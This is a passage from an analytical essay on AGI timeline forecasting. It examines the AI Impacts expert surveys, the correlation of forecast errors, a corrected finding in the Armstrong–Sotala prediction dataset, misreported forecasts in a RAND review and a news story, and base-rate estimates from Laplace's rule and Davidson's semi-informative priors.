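That preliminary exercise may be the best explanation. Respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, then looked for the occupation that would be hardest to automate, and then gave a date for all occupations. That date depends on the hardest occupation, which they had just been thinking about. The HLMI date also depends on the hardest task, but the question didn't prompt respondents to look for it. If this is right, 2047 is probably too early as an answer to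 the question asked, because many respondents were imagining a machine that does *most* tasks. Researchers could test this by first asking respondents which task will be automated last, then asking them for an HLMI date.

The 2116 date isn't necessarily better, since thinking hard about surgeons may make automation seem further off than it is. But according to Adamczewski, the HLMI date has been far more widely reported, and a reader who sees only that date won't know the other exists.

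### How the dates have moved

| Survey | People answering about HLMI | Median date, HLMI | Years away | Median date, full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | Up to 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, and later changes to the data cleaning moved it by a year.)

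The forecast date hardly moved for six years, then came 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were 14 months apart. The larger and broader sample in 2023 doesn't explain the change. AI Impacts had previously invited authors from only two conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at those conferences had very similar opinions to everyone else's. The question form doesn't explain it either, since even the 34-year forecast from the fixed-years form in 2023 was shorter than the combined forecast from 2022.

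The most obvious explanation for the shift is what happened between the two surveys, including the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But when Grace and colleagues asked in both years about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, the forecast dates came only one year closer on average, and eleven of them moved further away.

The respondents' forecasts for "every task" changed a great deal, while their forecasts for the listed tasks hardly changed. Perhaps they came to think that less would remain to be done after the listed tasks. It's also possible that a date for something as vague as "every task" depends heavily on the general mood, while a question about a specific task, such as laundry, makes people think about that task. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, and they have quite different implications for how seriously to take the 13-year change.

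AI Impacts ran the newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10%), and that 1,580 respondents remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. By October 2026 the answers were 22 months old. Respondents gave them a year before the change in coding agents that impressed Karpathy, and HLMI in 2042, which was 18 years away at the time, is now 16 years away. Still, these answers are more recent than those many readers will see. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

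### A standing panel

AI Impacts invites a new set of authors for each survey, while the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel every month. The panel's experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, and the institute also surveys the general public, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

In the Institute's 2026 update, the median superforecaster gave 2047 for AGI, compared with 2050 for the experts, both assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The superforecasters' date matches the 2047 in the AI Impacts survey only by coincidence. The Institute's definition leaves out physical work and requires only 90% of the tasks in each job, so its AGI should come well before a machine that can do everything. Assuming arrival before 2100 also makes the Institute's date earlier, and AI Impacts doesn't make that assumption.

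The Institute's panellists were forecasting when a majority of their own panel would agree that AGI had arrived, so somebody can eventually score their answers. That is hard to do with a question about "every task". The drawback is that a panellist who thinks AGI will arrive in 2035, but expects colleagues to be slow to accept it, should give a later date.

Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. In its panel report, the Institute itself originally wrote that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. It corrected the wording after criticism described in a comment under *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say the rapid scenario was the closest match. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, the average answer would be 23%, even though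 nobody thought it had any chance of winning the vote. The AGI question doesn't have this particular problem, because it asks when a majority will agree.

These forecasts also depend on who is asked. Portfolio notes that the median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, and that the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the forecasts. For example, experts thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

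*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* set out to examine both what people believe and why. This is an improvement on a form that asks only for three numbers, because reasons can show what people who forecast early and late dates disagree about, and critics can check them. But reasons alone don't produce a date, as Hassabis's lists of missing abilities showed.

### Which errors averaging removes

Averaging forecasts can reduce error because guesses that are too early offset guesses that are too late. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040, and one person guessed 2030 and another 2060. Their guesses were off by 10 and 20 years, but the average, 2045, is off by only five. If individual errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasters. If individuals typically miss by 20 years, the average of 1,714 forecasts should therefore miss by about half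 a year (20/√1,714). Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy guesses have been fairly accurate in other settings, but they leave open how informative their own survey's averages are.

Now suppose the guesses were 2050 and 2060. Their average, 2055, is wrong by 15 years, which is also the average error of the individual guesses. Surveying more people doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. AI researchers influence one another much as the heads of AI companies do, so they probably share some errors.

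The survey contains direct evidence that respondents' errors can run in the same direction. Hundreds of people answered each form of the HLMI question, so their individual errors should mostly have cancelled. The resulting dates were still 17 years apart, so they can't both be within eight years of the truth. At least one form pushed a large group of people in the same direction, and inviting another ten thousand wouldn't have corrected this. A bigger sample gives a more precise estimate of what researchers think on average. Grace and colleagues say that their narrower margin of error in 2023 came from having more respondents, not from greater agreement among them.

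Giving more weight to the better forecasters may not help much in choosing between early and late dates, though there is only a little evidence on this. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey, run between November 2024 and January 2025, in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was within the range of chance.

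So a year of results couldn't distinguish between the two camps. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree completely about what those scores will lead to. Good short-range forecasts are therefore not much help in choosing between AGI dates, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check anyone's long-range record against.

The average could still be informative if it pools good private reasons behind respondents' numbers. Some respondents surely have such reasons, but only 7.6% in 2023 said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues reasonably cite this as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, but it also suggests that most respondents had no worked-out forecast to report. Respondents spent perhaps 16 minutes on the entire questionnaire, which covered more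 than the HLMI date, and gave mostly round numbers.

I think the surveys are much better evidence about changes in opinion than about the date of HLMI. If the wording of a question makes everyone answer 15 years too late, it probably does so every time, and the error drops out when one survey is subtracted from another. The 13-year shift therefore deserves more attention than the resulting date of 2047, although opinion can shift because of publicity as well as evidence. The surveys don't provide a reason to pick ten years. The averaged curve from 2023 has a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031, which is far too high to ignore but well below even odds.

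## Past predictions and how their numbers are repeated

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so some of their dates have already passed. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would pass his test of conversational ability about 30% of the time. Nobody can yet check the dates in a recent survey, but a collection of old predictions shows what dates people tend to give and how some of them turned out. Writers on AGI have quoted one such collection for more than a decade, and one of the findings they repeat is based on a spreadsheet error.

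### Ninety-five predictions

The collection comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid two researchers to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for AI with roughly human abilities. The rest included plans, conditional scenarios and arguments that AI is impossible.

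Few of the 95 predictions came as a single year with a probability, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single date. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. If they gave a range, he used the midpoint. He counted a survey of many experts as one prediction, at the median expert's date. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions about AI a little below human level or well above it, because the list had about as many of one kind as of the other.

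Vague statements needed more judgement. "Within forty years" could mean a range, with a midpoint of 20 years, or an end date, which gives 40. Armstrong read extracts from the sources to decide such cases, but another reader might have decided some of them differently. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he also notes that the list includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

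The most common forecast was that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which accounted for 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) in the paper's count. The others were widely scattered, and gaps of fifty years between two experts' dates were common. Armstrong and Sotala mention one possible explanation for the cluster, that a date about twenty years away makes a person's work look relevant without any risk that they will be proven wrong during their career. The data can't show whether this is the reason, and a reasonable forecaster's date can also stay the same distance away as time passes.

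Ten years is shorter than the timelines in this cluster, so a ten-year forecast isn't simply the number people have always given, though it may have other faults.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea, sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives, perhaps because they hope it will save them from dying. For 55 predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster would die, and they compared that date with the predicted date for AI. The two dates were within five years of each other for only 12 predictions (22%). If the differences had been spread evenly over thirty years in each direction, about 17% would have been that close, so there is very little clustering to explain.

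AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* later reported a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI in a cleaned version of the data. This is further evidence against the idea that people predict AI for the end of their lives, which would lead older forecasters to give shorter waits.

The paper's treatment of failed predictions is less convincing. By 2012, 15 of the predicted dates had passed without human-level AI. Those 15 predictions had much the same distribution of waiting times as the full set, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a hint that newer forecasters were repeating old mistakes. But a prediction can fail only once its date has passed, so the failed group necessarily leaves out most of the long waits. A 1985 prediction that AI was sixty years away, for example, is old but hasn't failed yet. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between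 Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the related point that comparing failed predictions with all predictions is not the same as comparing old ones with new ones.

### The column that did not record expertise

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result is that experts and non-experts gave almost the same pattern of dates. They reported that 62 of the predictions came from experts and 33 from non-experts. The 16-to-25-year range held 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones. If AI researchers and journalists give the same dates, expertise doesn't seem to add anything, and there is little reason to prefer Karpathy's ten-year forecast to a columnist's.

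In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace, the lead author of the AI Impacts surveys, reported that the comparison was a mistake. She found that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had eight columns for how the forecaster had reached the date, such as by a causal model or a philosophical argument. One of these, "expert authority", applied to exactly 62 predictions and not to the other 33. Sotala thought that somebody must have misread this column as a list of experts, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was based on an error.

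"Expert authority" seems to have covered predictions where an expert gave a date from intuition without further argument, or where a non-expert relied on what experts had said. An AI researcher who calculated a date from trends in computing power would therefore have counted as a "non-expert". Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were in both groups, because the spreadsheet had several predictions from each and only some relied on authority. Brad Darrach, a magazine journalist, was classed as an expert, and Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, as a non-expert.

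So the paper really compared dates given on authority with dates given in some other way, and these looked much alike. Grace doubts that this is much evidence about whether stating a mechanism makes a difference to the date. Whether people mention their reasons on a given occasion is probably fairly random, and Kurzweil gives nearly the same date whether or not he brings up hardware. The groups are also too mixed to support a conclusion about anything else.

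The correction removes one apparently direct piece of evidence against listening to experts, but it doesn't establish the opposite finding. Grace did not have time to sort the forecasters properly and repeat the analysis, and even if experts do give different dates, those dates might not be more accurate. Kahneman and Klein's work still raises doubts about expert intuition here, because experts lack feedback on their AGI dates.

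The cluster, the wide disagreement and the lifetime test still hold because they don't depend on the misread column. Armstrong also made a new comparison for Grace's post, using four groups based on what the forecasters actually did. The last column of the table, added here for comparison, shows what share would fall 10 to 25 years ahead if all the predictions of less than 75 years were spread evenly.

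| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | 10–25 years, if evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 18% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 16% |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 10% |
| All | 36% | 22% | 16% |

Armstrong warns that the data is "incredibly sparse", but the differences between groups are large. People working specifically on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to put it 10 to 25 years away, and futurists resembled the AGI researchers. Most of the cluster therefore seems to come from people with a special interest in the subject. The cluster is also less sharp than it looked in 2012, because the same 36% now spans a wider range of years.

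### Who publishes a prediction

Someone who thinks AI is coming soon has more reason to write about it than someone who thinks it is a century away. Suppose a third of researchers expect AI in 20 years, a third in 50 years and a third later still. The median forecast among all researchers is 50 years. If researchers in the first group are three times as likely as the others to publish a prediction, they will write 60% of the published predictions (3 / (3 + 1 + 1)), and the median published prediction will be 20 years.

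The proportions in that example are roughly those of a real poll. In 1972, as AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI said when they expected human-level intelligence. The answers were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the poll, though it isn't clear that he ran it. (Another AI Impacts page gives the number of respondents as 63.)

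Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that early AI researchers are famous for absurdly optimistic predictions, but that these respondents don't seem especially optimistic. They were apparently more pessimistic than the people who made the six early public statements in the MIRI dataset, and about ten times as numerous. So the early field's reputation for optimism may come largely from the few researchers who made public predictions.

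The poll is fairly rough evidence. It offered no answer between 20 and 50 years, so a person who expected AI in 35 or 40 years probably chose 50, and the true median may have been somewhat earlier than the poll suggests. The 50-year predictions came due in 2022, so at least half of the respondents have now been wrong, on most definitions of human-level AI. Grace's figure from January 2015, that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet been proven wrong, is therefore out of date.

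Later polls also gave longer waits than the published predictions did. The six earliest in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* date from 1972 to 2011. One has a median somewhere between 23 and 43 years ahead, and the other five have medians of at least 31 years. Most respondents were not a random sample of the field, and AI Impacts thinks that several groups probably over-represented optimists. If so, the gap between published predictions and typical opinion in the field was larger than these medians suggest.

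Optimists may be over-represented through career choice as well as publishing. People who think human-level AI is achievable soon are more likely to go into AI, and more likely still to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* concludes that experts probably underestimate the time to human-level AI for this reason, apparently by decades, but this is an estimate of the bias, not a measurement. The differences between the groups could also arise because people who study AGI most closely know something that the others don't.

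### The corrected finding in a 2026 review

Ten years after Grace's post, Sarma and colleagues repeat the finding about experts in their review for RAND. They write that an analysis of 95 timeline predictions found expert forecasts to be "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". They don't mention the correction, which AI Impacts published, though they cite another page from that website on selection bias among optimistic experts.

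They cite the 2015 reprint of Armstrong and Sotala's *How we're predicting AI–or failing to*, which makes the same claim in its abstract. Grace's correction appeared a year later on a different website. The error is understandable, because anyone who checks the quotation against the paper will find it there word for word.

Sarma and colleagues say that language models did the primary drafting, at first from what the models had learned in training. The researchers found that the models sometimes invented references or misattributed quotations, so at the end every co-author independently reviewed every reference. This catches a paper that doesn't exist or a quotation that isn't in it, but not an accurately quoted finding that later turned out to be wrong, unless someone also checks what others have since written about the paper.

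It's unclear whether the language models introduced this mistake, because people also repeat outdated findings and the review doesn't record who or what introduced this one. The mistake does little harm to the argument it appears in. That argument is that nobody has a track record on AGI because AGI hasn't arrived, which is true with or without the 95 predictions.

The cluster of predictions putting AGI 15 to 25 years away has also been described inaccurately. It came from a collection made up mostly of individual published predictions, but Sarma and colleagues write in an appendix that early expert surveys showed this persistent tendency. Those surveys mostly gave longer waits. Sarma and colleagues also note that the 2023 survey median of 2047 falls within the same range, and they leave open whether progress in AI has really broken the old pattern. AI Impacts' respondents, however, put HLMI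 45 years away in 2016 and 38 years away in 2022. If survey respondents had always said "about twenty years", there would be good reason to ignore them when they say it again, but these respondents came to that range only recently, so something must have changed their minds.

### A January date in an October headline

Forecasts are easier to misreport than findings because the forecaster can revise them at any time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported on 12 October that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034.

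Voss writes that Kokotajlo made this revision in January, but the headline is in the present tense, and by October the forecast was nine months old. A reader who saw only the headline would have thought that a prominent forecaster was becoming more cautious, when his group's most recent change, in April, had moved its dates earlier again.

2034 was also probably never Kokotajlo's date for AGI. Further down, Voss writes that the January estimate put autonomous coding systems in the early 2030s and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, around 2034. AGI would normally come before superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues, citing a January 2026 post that Kokotajlo wrote with two co-authors, say the forecast moved from about 2027 to about 2030. If 2030 was his date for something like AGI and 2034 his date for superintelligence, the two accounts are compatible and the headline's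 date for AGI is about four years too late.

Much of the other evidence in the article is older than the revision. It includes a 2024 remark by the AI researcher François Chollet, which Voss notes had recently begun to circulate again, a January 2025 comment by Marcus, and a March 2025 survey. These can still be good evidence, but they were not reactions to the AI systems of October 2026, and next to newer comments they can look like part of a new wave of doubt. The article also includes some newer evidence, such as Marcus's point that the record score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index of AI capabilities in September 2026 did not break from the existing trend.

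Similarly, Sarma and colleagues cite Karpathy, alongside Kokotajlo, as a forecaster who moved his AGI date further into the future in late 2025, but they don't give an earlier date for him. Karpathy had said that AGI was a decade away when other people expected it sooner, so he was disagreeing with them rather than revising his own forecast.

### How many forecasts there really are

Repetition can also make one forecast look like several. Some people work out their own date for AGI, but many defer partly to somebody who has studied the question more closely. The MIRI dataset shows traces of this deference. It had a category for restatements of earlier predictions and counted non-experts who relied on experts under "expert authority". Deference probably affects surveys too, since few respondents say they have thought a great deal about when HLMI will arrive.

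Deferring to a famous forecast often makes sense for an individual forecaster, but it makes the average of many forecasts less accurate. Suppose twenty people each make their own forecast, with independent errors that are typically 20 years. The average of their forecasts will typically be wrong by about 4.5 years (20/√20). Now suppose each person gives half the weight to their own view and half to the same famous forecast, which is no better than theirs. Each person's typical error falls to 14 years (20/√2) because they are averaging two opinions. But all twenty answers now share the famous forecast's error, which doesn't cancel, so the typical error of their average rises to about 10 years. The answers also move closer together, so an outsider would see experts converging even though the typical error of their average has more than doubled.

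A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasts that a group is worth. If there are *n* forecasts with errors of the same typical size σ, and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them, then the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent forecasts has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

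In the example, *r* is 0.5 because half the variance in each person's answer comes from the famous forecast. Twenty forecasts are then worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent ones. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so here even a million forecasts are worth no more than two independent ones.

Even a much weaker correlation greatly increases the error in a large survey's average. In the earlier example, the average of the 1,714 HLMI answers from 2023 was typically off by only about half a year, assuming independent errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average is only as accurate as that of about ten independent answers, and its typical error is more than six years.

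Nobody can measure *r* for AGI forecasts until AGI arrives and the errors are known. We can't infer it from how closely the forecasts agree either, since people may agree because they copied each other or because they all have good evidence. Estimating *r* therefore requires looking at how the forecasters got their numbers.

This is a problem for one of the main claims in the RAND review. Sarma and colleagues write that several independent approaches all show AGI dates moving earlier, and that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal". They rely mainly on three sources. The date in the AI Impacts survey moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. The median on Metaculus, a website that scores forecasts from the public, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who built an influential model based on computing power, moved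 her median from about 2050 to about 2040 between 2020 and 2022.

If the errors in these three had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, they would be equivalent to about 1.2. The correlation is probably fairly high, because researchers, Metaculus users and modellers all saw the same AI systems come out and can read one another's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues write that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors, and they call for more varied methods to find out whether the apparent agreement reflects shared blind spots. Yet they rate the shift toward earlier dates as a highly robust signal, on a scale that is supposed to take independence into account.

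They also cite an "independent European policy assessment", which concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. They say it reviewed the same evidence, and their reference list shows that RAND published it. A second group reading the same material can catch mistakes in the first group's reading, but it adds little new evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Agreement among the three methods is much stronger evidence if they moved independently. Suppose one method's move toward an earlier date is as informative as the hypothetical expert's "within ten years", which raised the probability that AGI is near from 50% to 67%. Three independent moves would raise it from 50% to 89%. But if all three methods are reacting to the same impressive chatbot and would always move together, the probability rises only to 67%.

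The three methods are probably partly independent, because they don't share all their weaknesses. A badly worded survey question can't move the median on Metaculus, and the price of computer chips, which goes into models like Cotra's, doesn't depend on what anybody thinks about AGI. So the agreement makes it unlikely that the whole shift is an accident of one method. It gives much less support to any particular date, and the three dates are still up to 14 years apart.

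More independent evidence would require a method that doesn't draw on the same recent AI systems or on people's reactions to them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasts based on the history of technology in general may be less exposed to these shared errors.

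## Dates drawn from base rates

A forecaster can also set aside expert opinion and recent AI systems and start from a base rate, meaning how often similar projects have succeeded. The most thorough attempt to do this for AGI is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that people usually treat as the start of AI research. Each year this person hears how much work and computing power has gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asked what this person could reasonably believe about the years ahead.

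He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

### Laplace's rule

The simplest base-rate forecast uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, the rule assumes that AGI has the same unknown chance *p* of arriving in each year of research, and that before the first year, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

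For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that another *m* years will fail after *n* years already have, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of success within those *m* years is therefore

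*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

From 1956 to 2026 is 70 years, so *n* = 70. This assumes AGI does not exist yet, which some researchers dispute. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 10/81, or 12%. The chance of AGI within *m* years reaches one half when *m* equals *n* + 1, so the median wait is 71 years, which gives a date of 2097.

Laplace's assumption is far too optimistic about the early years. It gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within the first ten. As Davidson points out, even someone who knew nothing about AI would know that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

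The early predictions also depend on the unit of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. They disagree because they unknowingly started with different probabilities for a decade without earthquakes, 1/2 for the first seismologist and 1/11 for the second.

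They solve this by treating time as continuous. After *T* years without success, the chance of success within *t* more years is then *t*/(*T* + *t*), so the median remaining wait is also *T* years.

For AGI, the choice of time unit now makes little difference. The chance of arrival within ten years is 12.5% if we count in months, 12% in years and 11% in decades. Overestimating the chance of arrival in the early years is a bigger problem, and the continuous rule doesn't fix it. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule works poorly when there was good reason to expect a long wait and the observations cover only a short time.

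### A lower starting chance

Davidson replaced Laplace's 50% with a number that the forecaster chooses, the first-trial probability. If a trial is one calendar year, this is the chance that the first year of research produces AGI. If it is 1/*N*, the chance of success within *m* years after *n* failures becomes

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Setting it to 300 has the same effect as adding 298 imaginary years of failure before 1956. A forecaster using that value in 1956 would have given AGI a median wait of 299 years.

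(The formula uses Davidson's preferred value for another input, which controls how quickly failures lower the forecast. Other values that he finds reasonable make little difference when *N* is 300.)

To choose *N*, he looked at four reference classes, groups of cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | Suggested chance for the first year | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
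| Ambitious technologies that a serious field of science or engineering is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

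For the first class he listed 11 achievements, which took a median of 75 years. He set his cautious estimate much lower than that median suggests, partly because a list of successes leaves out projects that failed. His estimate for the second class assumes that two such transformations have happened in history.

The third class works as a consistency check. If researchers are trying to build ten transformative technologies and each has a high annual chance of success, we should expect several to succeed every decade, and we don't see that. The best data, which AI Impacts collected, is on mathematical conjectures, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

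Davidson settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. His report gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as it looked after 2020. The end of 2036 is now about ten years away, so we can update the forecast with the same formula.

| Chance for the first year | Chance by 2036, from 2020 | Chance within ten years, from 2026 | Median wait from 2026 |
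|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 71 years |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 119 years |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 169 years |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 369 years |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1,069 years |

The chances have fallen mostly because the forecast covers ten years instead of 16. The extra years without AGI matter much less. With a first-year chance of 1/300, a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI a 3.2% chance of arriving within ten years, and seventy years without AGI have lowered this only to 2.6%.

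These figures show that researchers' long lack of success is, on its own, only weak evidence that AGI isn't close. Davidson notes that a very low forecast has to come mainly from a belief that AGI was always likely to take centuries.

### What counts as a trial

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1956, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial.

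One is a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done, measured in researcher-years. Going from 1,000 to 1,010 researcher-years then counts as much as going from 1,000,000 to 1,010,000. He justifies this with a common economic model in which each 1% increase in total research raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage. He assumes that each such rise is equally likely to produce AGI.

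This definition gives the same answer as calendar years if AI research grows as fast as a typical field. He mainly uses 4.3% a year for a typical field, but his preferred estimate for AI is about 11%, based on the growth in published papers. Each year of AI research then counts as about two and a half ordinary years, which raises his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. If that growth has continued since, the chance of AGI within ten years of 2026 is about 5%.

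The other definition is a 1% increase in the computing power that developers have used for their largest AI system. Under this definition, his central estimate for 2036 is 15%, but it depends heavily on future spending. In one version, the chance is 7% if the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. His estimates are higher if he starts counting when a system's training first used as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. Developers had passed that point only recently, so there were few failures to count. To update these figures, we would need to know how much computing power developers use now and will use in 2036.

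Davidson combined the three definitions, giving each an initial weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI by 2020 look likely. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. For 2036, more pessimistic inputs gave 1% and more optimistic inputs gave 18%. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. That is the closest his report comes to a current figure, though its forecasts of research and computing power are now several years old.

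None of these estimates is anywhere near 50%. But it's possible to get a ten-year median from Laplace's reasoning by counting effort directly.

If each researcher-year has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and nobody knew much about this chance beforehand, the median amount of effort still needed equals the effort already spent, by Sevilla and Erdil's rule. If effort grows exponentially, the median wait is therefore the time total effort takes to double, however long people have been trying.

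If effort grows about 7% a year, it doubles every ten years, and the median wait is ten years. At 11% growth the median wait is 6.6 years, and at 4.3% it is about 16. Seventy years without AGI can therefore support a median wait of 71 years if the forecaster counts years, or 6.6 years if the forecaster counts researcher-years and assumes 11% growth.

A commenter under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar result with a different argument. If the number of people who wonder when AGI will arrive grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of everyone who ever wonders will do so during the last doubling, so someone picked at random from among them should expect AGI fairly soon. The short wait again follows from assuming exponential growth.

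The result also holds only if the prior belief is weak. Suppose that in 1956 people had good reason to expect AGI to take ten times as much effort as researchers have now spent. The median effort still needed would then be eleven times the effort spent so far, bringing the total to twelve times its present level. That takes about 3.6 doublings, or 36 years if total effort doubles every ten years.

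Davidson rejects this way of counting. Even after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort without success, the method would assign just as high a probability to success in the following year. It also ignores diminishing returns to research. In his economic model, counting raw researcher-years is justified only if the parameter describing how much earlier discoveries help with later ones has one specific value, and he knows of no evidence that it does. The number of researchers also can't grow by 11% a year for long, since they would soon make up most of the world's population.

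His first and last objections are about the distant future and don't rule out another ten years of growth. Diminishing returns are a more immediate problem. To get a ten-year median this way, a forecaster has to believe that a researcher-year today is as likely to produce AGI as one in 1970. That may be true, because researchers now have much better tools, but the seventy years without AGI don't show it.

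### Why a date can keep receding

If total effort doubles every ten years, the chance that AGI hasn't arrived after *t* more years is (1/2)^(*t*/10). This implies a constant hazard rate of 6.7% a year, which keeps the median arrival date ten years away. Each year without AGI lowers the forecaster's estimate of the chance that any single researcher-year will produce it, but growth in the number of researchers exactly offsets this.

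A forecaster who was certain of the hazard rate from the start would also keep saying ten years, just as someone who knows a die is fair doesn't change the odds of a six after a long run without one. But nobody knows the hazard rate for AGI that well. Davidson thinks an annual chance of 1/300 is a reasonable starting point but would be unreasonable to keep after 10,000 years of failure.

With Laplace's rule and calendar years, the median date recedes even faster. In 2006, after fifty years without AGI, it was 2057. By 2026, another twenty years without AGI had pushed it back forty years, to 2097. A forecaster who applies the rule correctly can therefore seem to be always postponing the date.

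With a constant hazard rate of 6.7% a year, the average wait for AGI is about 15 years, however much time has already passed. There is a 93.3% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in the next year, which moves the expected date one year later, and a 6.7% chance that it does, about 14 years earlier than expected. These possibilities nearly cancel out (0.933 × 1 ≈ 0.067 × 14), so the forecast satisfies the principle that forecasters shouldn't expect their next revision to go in either direction on average. Even a consistent forecaster would therefore usually postpone the date by a little many times before AGI arrives.

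### Checking the rates against the record

A forecast date that keeps receding can be consistent and still come from the wrong hazard rate. We can test a rate by calculating how likely it made the past seventy years without AGI. If the median wait had been ten years throughout, the chance of reaching 2026 without AGI would have been (1/2)^7, or 0.8%. With a constant median of twenty years, which is within the 15 to 25 years that published predictions cluster around, the chance would have been (1/2)^3.5, or 9%.

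| Assumption since 1956 | Chance of no AGI by 2026 | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ten-year median | 0.8% | 50% |
| Constant twenty-year median | 9% | 29% |
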